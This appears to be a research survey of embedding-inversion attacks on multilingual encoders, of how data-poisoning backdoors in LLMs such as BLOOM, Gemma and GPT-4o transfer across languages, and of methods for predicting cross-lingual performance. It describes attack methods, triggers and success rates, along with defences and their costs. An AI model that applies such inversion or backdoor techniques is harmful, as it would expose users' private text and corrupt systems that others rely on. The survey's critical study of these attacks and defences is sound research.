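An attacker builds an inversion model by encoding ordinary sentences and training a text generator to predict each sentence from its vector. The attacker then applies the model to stolen vectors. Vec2text (Morris et al., 2023) adds a second model that corrects the first guess. The method encodes the guess, compares its vector with the stolen one, and revises the text to bring the two vectors closer, often over many rounds.

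*Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* (2024) tested this method on 32-token English passages. The method reconstructed 82% of them word for word from GTR, an English encoder, and 35% from multilingual-e5, which is based on XLM-R. GTR may have been easier to invert because it has the same architecture as the attacker's generator.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried vec2text on two commercial encoders, with English texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows the percentage of texts the attack reproduced exactly, ignoring capitalization.

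| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health texts may be easy to recover because many start with phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which a generator could guess without the vector. The experiment has no baseline for this guessing. GTR's score is also far below the earlier 82%, so these figures depend heavily on the attack. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and tested on kinds of text that differed from the training data.

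### A linear map between two encoders

Vec2text needs millions of training pairs from the victim's encoder. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced this to 1,000 or fewer. They train a generator on public text to invert the attacker's own encoder, then translate the victim's vectors into that encoder's space with a single table of numbers, W. To find W, the attacker needs a few leaked texts with their vectors:

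minimise Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

Here vᵢ is the victim's vector for leaked text i, and aᵢ is the vector the attacker's encoder gives the same text. This works if the two encoders arrange texts in similar ways, much as Wu and colleagues could rotate one monolingual BERT's vectors onto another's.

The score is Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. On English web text, with 1,000 leaked pairs, *ALGEN* scores 39.9 on mBERT's vectors and 41.5 on those of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Random vectors score 7.1, and the attacker's own vectors, which need no map, score 54.2. Vec2text scores below 20 with the same 1,000 pairs. With a single leaked pair, *ALGEN* scores about 10, which the paper describes as partial success, though it is only three points above random.

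A program marked the names, dates and numbers in the original and reconstructed texts to check whether sensitive details leaked, which overlap in wording doesn't show. For mBERT, the two sets matched with an F1 of 19.7 overall, 28.0 for organisations and 15.1 for dates.

### From English to French, German and Spanish

The researchers trained a generator in each of four languages and used each one to attack vectors in all four, with 1,000 leaked pairs in the target language. An attack trained on English is therefore not strictly zero-shot, because attacking French vectors, for example, requires some French pairs to fit the map. The table shows Rouge-L scores for mBERT's vectors.

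| Generator trained on | English text | French text | German text | Spanish text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.3 | 11.7 | 4.5 | 11.8 |
| French | 5.9 | 22.8 | 1.9 | 12.1 |
| German | 14.3 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Spanish | 5.2 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 21.7 |

The English-trained attack keeps about 55% of its English score in French and Spanish but only 21% in German. The results are similar on OpenAI's embeddings, with scores of 24.2 for English, 11.6 for French, 5.0 for German and 11.4 for Spanish.

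German text may be no safer than text in the other languages. The German generator scores only 24.8 even on vectors from the attacker's own encoder, FLAN-T5, compared with 53 to 54 for the other languages, so FLAN-T5 seems to handle German badly. An encoder that handles German better might raise every score in the German column.

### The right meaning in the wrong language

In an example from the paper, the attack reconstructed the French text "un composé organique qui ne contient que du carbone" (an organic compound that contains only carbon) as "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The reconstruction reveals most of the meaning but shares no word with the original, so its Rouge-L is zero. Translated into French, it becomes "un composé chimique composé de carbone". Three words now match in order, out of six in the reconstruction and nine in the original, so Rouge-L rises to 2 × 3 / (6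 + 9), or 40%.

The researchers therefore ran the reconstructions through a translation program and scored them again. For mBERT's vectors, translation raised the English-trained attack's score by 1.4 points in French, 0.8 in Spanish and 0.3 in German. The French-trained attack's score on English text rose more, by 3.6 points.

Translation closes only a small part of the measured gap between English and French, and a correct paraphrase still loses points for using different words. The paper points out that an attacker may prefer English output to an accurate reconstruction in a language they can't read. A better test would ask readers what they learnt from each reconstruction.

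### Sharing maps between related languages

With few leaked texts, many different maps fit equally well. The vectors of mT5, for instance, have 768 numbers, so ten French texts leave the map largely undetermined. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAGO*, narrow the choice by using samples from similar languages. They fit one map for each of seven West European languages (English, German, French, Dutch, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) and require the maps of similar languages to stay close:

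minimise Σᵢ ½(‖Aᵢ − VᵢWᵢ‖² + λ‖Wᵢ‖²)

subject to |Wᵢ − Wⱼ| ≤ ε for each linked pair of languages i and j

Vᵢ and Aᵢ hold the victim's and the attacker's vectors for the leaked texts in language i. The λ term keeps the entries of each map small, and ε is the largest difference allowed between matching entries in two linked maps. If ε is very large, the languages no longer influence each other, and the method becomes a version of ALGEN. A second variant replaces the strict limit on these differences with a penalty.

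The table shows Rouge-L for French text, with the generator trained on English and mT5 as the victim.

| Leaked samples per language | ALGEN | LAGO, strict limit | LAGO, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| 300 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 12.3 |

The paper describes the improvement as 10 to 20%. For French, the better variant gains 8% with ten samples, 11% with 100, 20% with 300 and 3% with 1,000. These gains are relative, and the largest is about two points on a 100-point scale. English text scores only about 25 with 1,000 samples, so neither method recovers most of the French wording.

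With ten samples, ALGEN's mapped vectors already have a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the correct ones, although the recovered text has a Rouge-L of only 10.1. An encoder's vectors often point in similar directions, so a map that returned roughly the same average vector every time could also get a high cosine similarity while revealing very little about the text.

Yu and colleagues see the gains as evidence that language similarity helps the attack. Part of the benefit may come from having more data, since a French map with ten samples of its own can also use the samples from the linked languages. Linking French to an unrelated language with equally many samples would help separate the two explanations.

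### Other scripts and families

A generator that has learnt only Latin letters can't write Hindi in Devanagari, though it might still produce an English version of a Hindi text. Chen, Biswas and colleagues avoided this limit in *Against All Odds* (2024) by using mT5 as the generator. They attacked multilingual-e5 embeddings of text in 20 languages from eight families and 12 scripts. They trained the attacks on 12 of these languages, alone or in pairs, but never on English, so the results mainly show what an attacker can do with plenty of text in the target language.

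Using between 600,000 and a million sentences per language, the attack reached BLEU scores (here out of 100) of 44.5 in Kazakh and 43.6 in Mongolian, compared with 31.4 in German and 22.3 in Hindi. mBERT recognises names in Mongolian poorly, yet Mongolian was among the easiest languages to reconstruct from multilingual-e5, so poor encoder performance in a language doesn't automatically protect it. Chinese scored 17.5 and Japanese 8.6. The low Japanese score doesn't show that Japanese is safe, because BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words and, by the paper's count, the Japanese texts average fewer than three words.

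The next table compares BLEU when the researchers trained the attack on the target language alone and together with a second language.

| Target | Alone | Partner with the same script | Partner from the same family | Partner with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 25.0 | Arabic 50.1 | Hindi 32.8, Gujarati 33.0 | Turkish 31.8 |
| Hindi | 22.3 | – | Gujarati 28.7, Punjabi 28.9 | Turkish 28.6, Kazakh 24.0 |
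| Kazakh | 44.5 | Mongolian 52.4 | Turkish 49.9 | Gujarati 38.2, Hindi 36.6 |
| Turkish | 24.5 | German 33.3 | Kazakh 33.6 | Hindi 25.6, Gujarati 24.3 |

Adding Arabic doubled the score for Urdu, although the two languages share only a script and are unrelated. Adding a related language helped Urdu and Hindi hardly more than adding Turkish did. The evidence that a shared language family helps looks stronger for Kazakh and Turkish, but their pairs that shared neither script nor family had only 600,000 sentences of Kazakh or Turkish instead of a million, which could explain much of those pairs' disadvantage.

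Training was also unstable. The correcting model produced nonsense when trained on Punjabi alone, and again when trained on Kazakh and Urdu together. The paper says that Punjabi gave meaningful sentences only when paired with a related language, but its control experiment reached 46.7 for Punjabi paired with Kazakh, which is unrelated. The Punjabi-only failure is more likely to be one bad run than a sign that Punjabi needs a related language.

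Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, examined how far these attacks' output strays into other languages. An attack trained on Arabic, for example, often produced English when the hidden text was in Meadow Mari, a Uralic language missing from mT5's pre-training. Output tended to stray more in languages with a larger share of mT5's pre-training text (correlation 0.71), and strayed less in Gujarati, Punjabi and Urdu. Output that strayed more also tended to have lower BLEU (correlation −0.62), but this doesn't show that less meaning leaked, because BLEU falls automatically when the words are in the wrong language.

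It is also unclear whether multilingual encoders leak more than monolingual ones. In Hebrew and Chinese, text recovered from multilingual-e5 embeddings had BLEU scores of 18.8 and 17.5, compared with 10.6 and 6.0 for monolingual encoders. But in English, 82% of reconstructions were exact for the monolingual encoder and only 35% for the multilingual one. The encoders also differ in many other ways, so the number of languages may not explain these results.

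### Defences and what they cost

Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024) warn that defences developed for English may fail for multilingual models. Their paper, *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*, is the final version of the earlier study. According to the ALGEN paper, they found that random noise protected vectors from single-language encoders well, but protected those from multilingual encoders less. They propose a masking defence and report that it works for both types of encoder.

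The later ALGEN experiments don't show this difference, although the researchers tested defences only on English text. They added a random number to each entry of a vector and rescaled the result. At a noise level of 0.05, Rouge-L fell from 37.4 to 22.3 for GTR and from 35.5 to 22.3 for mBERT. The next table shows how the noise affects the accuracy of a classifier that uses the vectors for natural language inference.

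| Noise level | mBERT, Rouge-L | mBERT, accuracy | OpenAI ada-002, Rouge-L | OpenAI ada-002, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 57.0 | 38.2 | 74.5 |
| 0.01 | 34.2 | 57.0 | 35.6 | 67.0 |
| 0.05 | 22.3 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 18.7 | 43.0 | 18.7 | 44.0 |
| 0.5 | 13.8 | 35.0 | 14.8 | 37.0 |

Random vectors score 12.4 on these texts, so only the strongest noise stops the attack, and at that level the classifier's accuracy is close to chance. The accuracies come from 200 test pairs, so differences of a few points are unreliable. OpenAI's vectors have 1,536 numbers and a length of 1. Noise at 0.01 therefore has a length of about 0.4, while noise at 0.05 has a length of about 2, twice the vector's own length.

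Shuffling the numbers in a vector, or mixing them with a secret table, barely hindered the attack. Both are fixed linear changes, so the attacker can train a map to largely undo them.

Differential privacy adds noise to limit how much the result can reveal about the original. The limit is set by ε, with smaller values giving more protection. At every setting tested on these texts, Rouge-L was between 10.9 and 13.4, about the level of random vectors, and at ε = 12 the classifier remained almost as accurate as without protection. The ALGEN paper counts differential privacy as a failed defence because the attack kept more than 25% of its original Rouge-L. But random vectors also exceed that threshold, scoring 29% of the undefended result even for T5, the encoder that leaked most.

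That looks like a good tradeoff against this particular attack. However, the protected vectors must still contain information, since a classifier still works on them, and an attacker with far more leaked pairs might be able to extract it too. Stronger protection lowers accuracy further, from about 60% at ε = 12 to 40% at ε = 1.

Yu and colleagues also tested differential privacy as a defense against attacks trained on English and used on other languages. Rouge-L fell below 2.5 for French but stayed at around 13 for English, so they concluded that cross-lingual attacks are more sensitive to noise. But random vectors also give a score of roughly 13 on English text of this kind. The noise probably stopped both attacks, and the English score stayed higher because random English output shares common words with the original English text.

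Elaasar and Lopes tested no defences, but they recommend access controls and retention rules for stored vectors that match the sensitivity of the original text. These measures don't reduce the vectors' accuracy, and they apply equally to text in any language.

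## Does a backdoor planted in one language act in others?

A backdoor planted in one language can act in others, but the results differ greatly between models. When researchers poisoned French training data for GPT-4o, the backdoor worked in 99.5% of tests on average across 12 languages. In toxicity classifiers built on the multilingual model Aya, a backdoor planted in one of six languages worked in under 1% of tests in the other five. All these experiments used models that generate text, not mBERT or another encoder.

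### How poisoned text could affect another language

Because a model's languages share its layers, the link it learns between the trigger and the attacker's output can carry over to other languages in two ways. A fixed string can carry the backdoor over because it has the same vocabulary entries in every language. A translated trigger can do so only if the model represents it much like the original, and the same alignment lets harmless skills transfer between languages. Clean examples in the other languages may not prevent either kind of transfer, because they rarely contain the trigger and so don't teach the model to ignore it.

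### One or two poisoned languages out of twelve

*TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) poisoned instruction-tuning data, which pairs requests with good answers. Its main model was BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, which it trained on six European and six Asian languages. It translated the trigger, a short harmless sentence, into each test language.

When only one language was poisoned, the backdoor nearly always worked in that language but worked inconsistently in others. Poisoning Chinese, for example, gave success rates above 50% in English and Vietnamese. Poisoning two languages worked much better. The table shows average success rates in the ten unpoisoned languages when Spanish and Indonesian were poisoned, calculated from the scores for each language. BLOOM's pre-training included English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, but not German, Russian, Japanese,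 Korean or Thai.

| What the backdoor makes BLOOM do | Languages in its pre-training | Languages not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed hostile answer | 96.4 | 11.5 |
| Refuse the request, in English | 99.6 | 39.8 |
| Refuse it in the language of the request | 85.3 | 12.7 |
| Put a company's name in the answer | 99.1 | 1.2 |

Whether a language was included in pre-training mattered more here than its similarity to English. German is closely related to English and uses the same script, but the hostile answer never appeared in German, while it appeared in 92.3% of tests in Chinese. Languages missing from pre-training aren't always safe, though. Refusals in English appeared in 82.3% of tests in Russian, and when the trigger was a broad subject instead of a sentence, the success rate for hostile answers rose from 0% to 78% in German and from 8% to 98.5% in Japanese.

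He et al. summarise their results as success rates above 90% in more than seven of 12 languages. But for BLOOM with Spanish and Indonesian poisoned, three of the four attacks exceed 90% in exactly seven languages, including the two poisoned ones.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Within a family of models, backdoors seem to transfer better across languages when the model is larger. When the backdoor was meant to produce a refusal in the language of the request, the attack's average success rate on BLOOM nearly doubled between the version with 560 million parameters and the one with 7.1 billion. That average includes the two poisoned languages. If their rates stayed near 100% at every size, the average for the other ten languages rose from about 15% to 49%.

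The difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o is larger still for some languages. He and colleagues fine-tuned both on a single poisoned language.

| Poisoned language | Tested on | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Average of 12 languages | 70.8 | 97.0 |
| Thai | Other languages | 3.7 | 95.0 |
| European languages | Thai | 66.1 | 99.4 |

The attack's success rate on GPT-4o stayed above 95% when the trigger was reworded, so the model probably responds to the trigger's meaning. It might also respond to any remark that is out of place in a request. Testing it with unrelated remarks would show whether it does.

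Models trained mainly on English are vulnerable too. Gemma, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 95% across the 12 languages in three of the attacks and was more vulnerable than BLOOM in all of them. The published version of the study, by He, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports that Qwen2.5 is also vulnerable. But capability alone doesn't predict how vulnerable a model is. Llama 3 beats Gemma on several benchmarks, yet it averaged below 12% for hostile answers and English refusals, even with the poisoned languages included. It often gave the hostile answer or refusal in the language of the request, which the scoring didn't count. Counting these responses raised its rates a good deal, but they stayed below the other models' rates.

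He and colleagues also report an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages for GPT-4o. In this test, the request and the trigger were always in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and only the language of the answer changed. For answers in Yoruba, the rate was 95.7% when the poisoned language was French and 88.7% when it was Chinese. GPT-4o can therefore write a refusal in Yoruba, but this test doesn't show whether it would recognise a trigger in Yoruba.

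### Six languages in three families

Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, found much less transfer. They fine-tuned Aya, Llama 3.1 and Gemma to sort sentences into four levels of toxicity, and poisoned one language at a time so that neutral sentences containing a particular word would count as toxic. They didn't translate the word for each language. The study used English and German (Germanic), Spanish, Italian and Portuguese (Romance), and Hindi (Indo-Aryan).

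The next table averages the published success rates over the three models, for one trigger and the largest of three amounts of poisoned data.

| Language | Poisoned and tested in this language | Poisoned in this language, tested in the other five | Poisoned in another language, tested in this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.2 | 13.4 | 9.3 |
| German | 97.3 | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| Spanish | 89.9 | 17.6 | 8.8 |
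| Italian | 74.8 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Portuguese | 99.1 | 24.6 | 13.6 |
| Hindi | 91.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Backdoors hardly transferred between Hindi and the other languages in either direction. Language family explains less about transfer among the European languages. In Llama, poisoning Portuguese gave an attack success rate of 92.8% in German but 45.2% in Italian, which is more closely related to Portuguese. German was the language most affected by poisoning in others, but poisoning German had almost no effect on the other languages.

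Beniwal and colleagues report average attack success rates of 27.14% for Romance, 21.14% for Germanic and 15.96% for Indo-Aryan languages. They group the results by the family of the poisoned language and include tests in that language itself. A backdoor that always worked in its own language and never in the other five would average 16.7%, so Hindi's 15.96% means practically no transfer.

### Was Hindi really out of reach?

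In an earlier version of the study, *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh also tested a rare string in Latin letters. With the middle amount of poisoned data, backdoors planted in Gemma's five European languages worked in an average of 78.5% of tests in Hindi. The average from European sources was 58.5% for Spanish and 98.3% for Portuguese, so Hindi was no harder to reach than some European languages.

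When the string was spelled in Devanagari, the Hindi average fell to 0.4%. The results for the other languages are identical in the two experiments, so the researchers seem to have changed only the spelling in the Hindi tests. The model evidently didn't treat the two spellings as the same trigger. This result shows that the script of the trigger can determine whether the attack works, although both versions of the study conclude that transfer doesn't depend on similarity of script.

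The rates are also erratic. When Gemma's English data was poisoned using the Latin string, the average success rate in the other languages was 98% with the smallest amount of poison, 94% with the middle amount and 2% with the largest. More poison is unlikely to weaken an attack that much, so differences between training runs are a likely cause. The Gemma model trained without any poison was about 20 points less accurate on ordinary English sentences than one with a Spanish backdoor, which also suggests uneven training. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

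### Why the two studies differ

The disagreement is smaller than the headline figures suggest. TuBA's high rates for BLOOM come from poisoning two languages, and its high rates for GPT-4o come from a model fine-tuned only on the poisoned language. TuBA also reports a BLOOM experiment closer to Beniwal and colleagues' setup, with one language poisoned and clean training data in the other 11, and transfer was patchy there too.

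The type of trigger doesn't explain the gap. In BLOOM, an English trigger used unchanged in every language had an average success rate above 95% in three attacks, about 35 points higher than the translated trigger. The toxicity study also used a fixed word, so based on that result, its backdoor should have transferred easily to other languages.

The method of fine-tuning may matter more. Beniwal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that LoRA couldn't effectively plant a different kind of backdoor in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, while training all the parameters could. The larger models in the toxicity study learned their backdoors with LoRA, so LoRA could at most explain why the effect often stayed within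 one language. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same cross-lingual attack.

Li and colleagues also repeated a simplified version of TuBA on two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B, with poisoned data in English or Chinese. The backdoor failed to transfer to another language in all 24 combinations. They suggest that the models' multilingual ability was too weak. However, the English backdoor worked in only about 1% of English tests in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so there was hardly anything to transfer. The Chinese backdoors worked far more often in Chinese, so their failure to transfer is more informative. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor did transfer in the smallest BLOOM. Its average success rate across 12 languages was nearly 29%, which is more than the two poisoned languages could produce by themselves.

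### Do weakly represented languages escape?

The encoder research suggests that a backdoor should reach these languages less often. The results for BLOOM fit this prediction, as do those for Thai in GPT-3.5-turbo, which He and colleagues suspect had too little training in Thai. The difference for Thai disappears in GPT-4o. The results for Hindi depend on the trigger, so they don't clearly support the prediction.

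None of these experiments planted a trigger in Swahili, Yoruba or another language with very little training text. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) gives indirect evidence, since it studied reasoning in generative models rather than backdoors. Reasoning taught in one language transferred well to many others, but less well to Swahili and Telugu. A backdoor might still work in those two languages, because producing one fixed answer is much easier than solving a reasoning problem.

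The experiments suggest that a backdoor could transfer between languages in mBERT, but they don't support any particular success rate. People often use encoders for the toxicity study's task. But mBERT is smaller than any model in these studies, and it doesn't write answers, so results such as refusals have no direct equivalent. Fine-tuning mBERT on a poisoned English classification set and testing it in XNLI's other languages would show whether the backdoor transfers, and would take little compute.

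### Defences work unevenly

He et al. tried four defences on the BLOOM model with poisoned Spanish and Indonesian training data. ONION removes suspicious words from each input. Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on harmless examples in all 12 languages. BEEAR trains the model to resist the shifts in its internal vectors that backdoors tend to cause. The table shows how often, in percent, the hostile answer still appeared.

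| Language | No defence | ONION | Clean fine-tuning | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| English | 95.0 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| French | 98.7 | 51.3 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Portuguese | 96.3 | 96.3 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| Russian | 46.8 | 46.8 | 37.2 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | 99.8 | 99.7 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Chinese | 92.3 | – | 58.8 | 91.7 |

None of the three defenses weakened the backdoor in Spanish or Indonesian, and each helped in different languages. A developer who tested ONION only in French would greatly overestimate its effectiveness. The pattern also changes with the model. In GPT-4o with poisoned French data, ONION cut the attack's success rate from 95.3% to 44.7% in Japanese and from 100% to 58% in Thai, but made no difference in German, Spanish or Russian.

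CleanGen, the fourth defence, compares the model's choices with those of a clean reference model as the model generates text. It reduced hostile answers to zero in every language and English refusals to 10.3% or less. But it needs a reference model without a backdoor. When He and colleagues used one with a different backdoor, CleanGen blocked the original attack, but the reference model's backdoor worked in 55% to 61% of tests.

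Checking accuracy on clean text in each language may sometimes reveal poisoning. In the toxicity study's main experiment, Aya and Llama lost 8 to 23 points on clean sentences in the poisoned language, but less than three points in any other. A developer who tested only English could miss an attack planted in Italian. This check would probably not have detected TuBA, which barely changed BLOOM's scores on four standard benchmarks. Beniwal and colleagues looked for the trigger using a tool that traces how information moves through a model, and found no visible sign of it.

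Translation has been proposed as a defence against a related attack, *CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a particular combination of languages within one input triggers the backdoor. Translating everything into a single language removes that combination, but it only partly reduced the attack's success. Li and colleagues add that translation can lose some of the meaning. Translation would probably do even less against TuBA, whose trigger can still work after being translated.

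## Can success in an untested language be predicted?

A rough estimate is possible if researchers have already tested similar languages. The newest predictor, which covers school mathematics in 15 languages, misses a model's score in a left-out language by 6 percentage points on average. Predictions tend to fail for languages unlike any tested before, which are often the ones with no test data.

### Four conditions

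Any scheme, hostile or harmless, that relies on a model's second language has four requirements. The model must learn the task in the source language, be competent in the target language, and align the two languages in the way the task requires. Someone must also be able to check the output. Each requirement can go unmet even when the other three are met.

- Learning the task: one backdoor barely worked even in the language in which it was planted, so there was almost nothing to transfer.
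- Competence: mBERT is weak at Urdu inference even after training in Urdu, so good transfer from English helps little.
- Alignment: mBERT parses Japanese well after training on Japanese, but badly after training on English.
- Checking: choosing between versions of mBERT by their English scores usually gives the worse one for Turkish, and a developer without labelled Turkish text wouldn't notice.

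How strictly each condition applies depends on the attack. A stolen classifier has to label every sentence, while a backdoor may only need to produce one fixed answer, which an attacker can recognise without knowing the language. The conditions also tend to fail together, because a model trained on little text in a language is likely to be less competent in it and worse at aligning it with English.

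Most predictors use the amount of text as a rough sign of competence and the similarity between languages as a rough sign of alignment, rather than measuring either directly.

### Which source language will work best?

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, built a program called LangRank that ranks possible source languages for a given target. It learns from earlier transfer results, using features such as the size of the datasets, the words they share, and the distance between the languages in geography, ancestry and grammar. It predicts results for older types of models, not mBERT.

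They left out one language at a time and scored the program's top three suggestions:

DCG = Σᵢ (2^γᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

Here i is the position in the suggested ranking, and γ is 10 for the source language that actually works best, 9 for the next best, and so on down to 0. Dividing by the DCG of a perfect ranking gives the final score, shown below out of 100. A program that left out the best language but listed the next three in the right order would score 50.

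| Task | Best single feature | LangRank with all features |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Entity linking | 50.9 | 63.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 15.7 | 28.9 |
| Parsing | 52.3 | 65.0 |

Entity linking means matching a name in a text to its entry in an English database. LangRank found the best source for seven of the nine target languages in this task, but failed for Telugu and Uyghur. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to a small training set with no languages similar to these two. For Telugu, LangRank's choices were Amharic, Oromo and Malay, which were actually the 6th, 40th and 7th best sources. Comparing only the sounds that languages use would have given Punjabi, Hindi and Bengali, which ranked 2nd, 1st and 5th.

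Newer research still finds similarity useful. *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which choosing a source language by its distance from the target worked significantly better than using English. It also describes NNRank, a 2025 method that compares languages using a multilingual model's own vectors, which requires access to the model and raw text in each language. However, *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) tested 263 languages on tagging, parsing and topic classification, and found that the similarity measure that best predicted transfer depended on the task. Someone with a new task may therefore not know which measure to use.

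### Predicting the score itself

A ranking doesn't show whether the best source is good enough. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) trained a program to predict scores in nine tasks. The table shows the program's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, for three of those tasks.

| Task | Guessing the overall average | Guessing the target language's average | Predictor |
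|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 17.6 | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 29.1 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Entity linking | 18.7 | 8.6 | 7.8 |

These errors would probably be larger for a new language. Xia and colleagues removed results at random, so the predictor usually still had results for the same target language with other source languages. In tagging and entity linking, averaging those results was almost as accurate as the predictor.

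One of their translation tasks is a better test because each source language had only one result. Predictions for that task were off by 6.2 BLEU points, compared with 12.7 for guessing the average. BLEU scores for translation typically range from 1 to 40. Ten experienced translation researchers who made the same predictions were off by 7.3 points, even though they could see the other languages' results. The predictor was off by 6.0 points in that comparison.

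The predictor failed on translation into Spanish from Mapudungun, an indigenous language of Chile and Argentina. The Mapudungun sentences were much shorter on average than those in the predictor's training data, and it couldn't extrapolate to them. The problem also affects larger languages. When Xia and colleagues varied the amount of training text, the prediction error was 1.8 BLEU points for Turkish but 10.0 for Portuguese, because few results in the predictor's training data were as high as the Portuguese ones.

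The choice of languages to test also affects how accurate the predictions are. For the task of finding word translations, Xia and colleagues trained the predictor on the five most commonly tested pairs, all of which match English with German, Spanish or French. Its error on the remaining pairs was 43.4 points, close to that of the worst selection they could find. Training on five well-chosen datasets gave predictions about as accurate as training on most of the data, as the ordinary test did. The best selections included diverse languages and datasets of different sizes.

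### Predictions for mBERT and XLM-R

*Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues, 2021) tested how well performance can be predicted for mBERT and the larger XLM-R. The table shows the average prediction error, in points, for languages where the predictor already had some results and for languages where it had none.

| Model | Task | Some results | No results | Guessing the average |
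|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Inference | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| mBERT | Tagging | 6.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| mBERT | Name recognition | 9.4 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| XLM-R | Inference | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| XLM-R | Tagging | 8.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| XLM-R | Name recognition | 8.6 | 12.9 | 12.5 |

For a new language, the predictor was hardly better than guessing the average, and for mBERT's named entity recognition it was almost two points worse. Its errors in natural language inference were small, but guessing the average was nearly as accurate there.

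The predictor was much better at comparing languages. In a second experiment, with XLM-R trained on mixtures of languages, the predictor was right about whether a new language would score above or below another in 96% of comparisons for tagging and name recognition, and 98% for inference. Such comparisons could help a developer decide where to collect labels first, but they don't show whether a classifier is good enough to use.

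Srinivasan and colleagues also found languages that gained almost nothing from training in any other language. For XLM-R, these were Yoruba and Japanese in tagging, and Thai, Yoruba, Chinese and Japanese in name recognition. Many of these languages were also poor sources, so the researchers suspect that XLM-R doesn't support them well. For Japanese, the problem could be alignment instead, as it seems to be in mBERT's parsing.

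Combining results from several tasks can give a predictor more training data. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2022) did this for 11 tasks in *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models*. Most of the tasks had results in only 7 to 11 languages. The resulting predictor's error was 10% lower than that of the best predictor trained on one task, and 20% lower for tasks with ten languages or fewer.

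They also trained predictors on well-resourced languages and tested them on languages such as Swahili and Bengali. Single-task predictors sometimes did worse than a simple average, while predictors that combined tasks were much more accurate. But the combined predictors could use results for Swahili from other tasks, an advantage they wouldn't have for a language with no labelled test in any task.

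### The newest predictor

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates, translated them into 14 other languages and generated 20 versions of each by changing details such as names and numbers. Because the underlying problems are the same in every language, differences in difficulty between test sets matter less than in most earlier comparisons.

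Their formula estimates p, the chance of a correct answer. Without the smaller terms, it is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 1.77 × size + 0.77 × text + 0.67 × reasoning − 0.25 × distance

Size is the number of parameters, text is the number of web pages in the language, and distance is how much its grammar differs from that of English. All three are measured in standard deviations, with size and text on a logarithmic scale. Reasoning is 1 if the model reasons at length before answering and 0 otherwise. By this formula, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

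The researchers left out one language at a time and predicted the results in it. For a particular model, the average error was 6.0 points, 39% lower than if they had guessed the model's average in the other languages. For a language's average over all models, the error was 3.2 points. The next table shows how the error for a particular model changed when the researchers added some results from the left-out language.

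| Templates tested in the new language | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 2.7 |

Testing one or two templates made the estimate worse, probably because a single problem can be unusually easy or hard. Testing ten templates, or 200 questions, clearly improved it.

The formula's largest errors are for particular models. It predicted that Apertus-70B would score 75% in English, but the model scored 23%. Several large models also did far worse in Estonian than predicted. Adding the language features explained 92% of the differences between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models handle particular languages.

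Turc and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the model. Training on Chinese instead of English lowered the recovered share of Swahili inference performance by 9.0 points in mBERT but raised it by 4.8 points in mT5. Any rule based only on the distance between Chinese and Swahili would be wrong for one of the two models.

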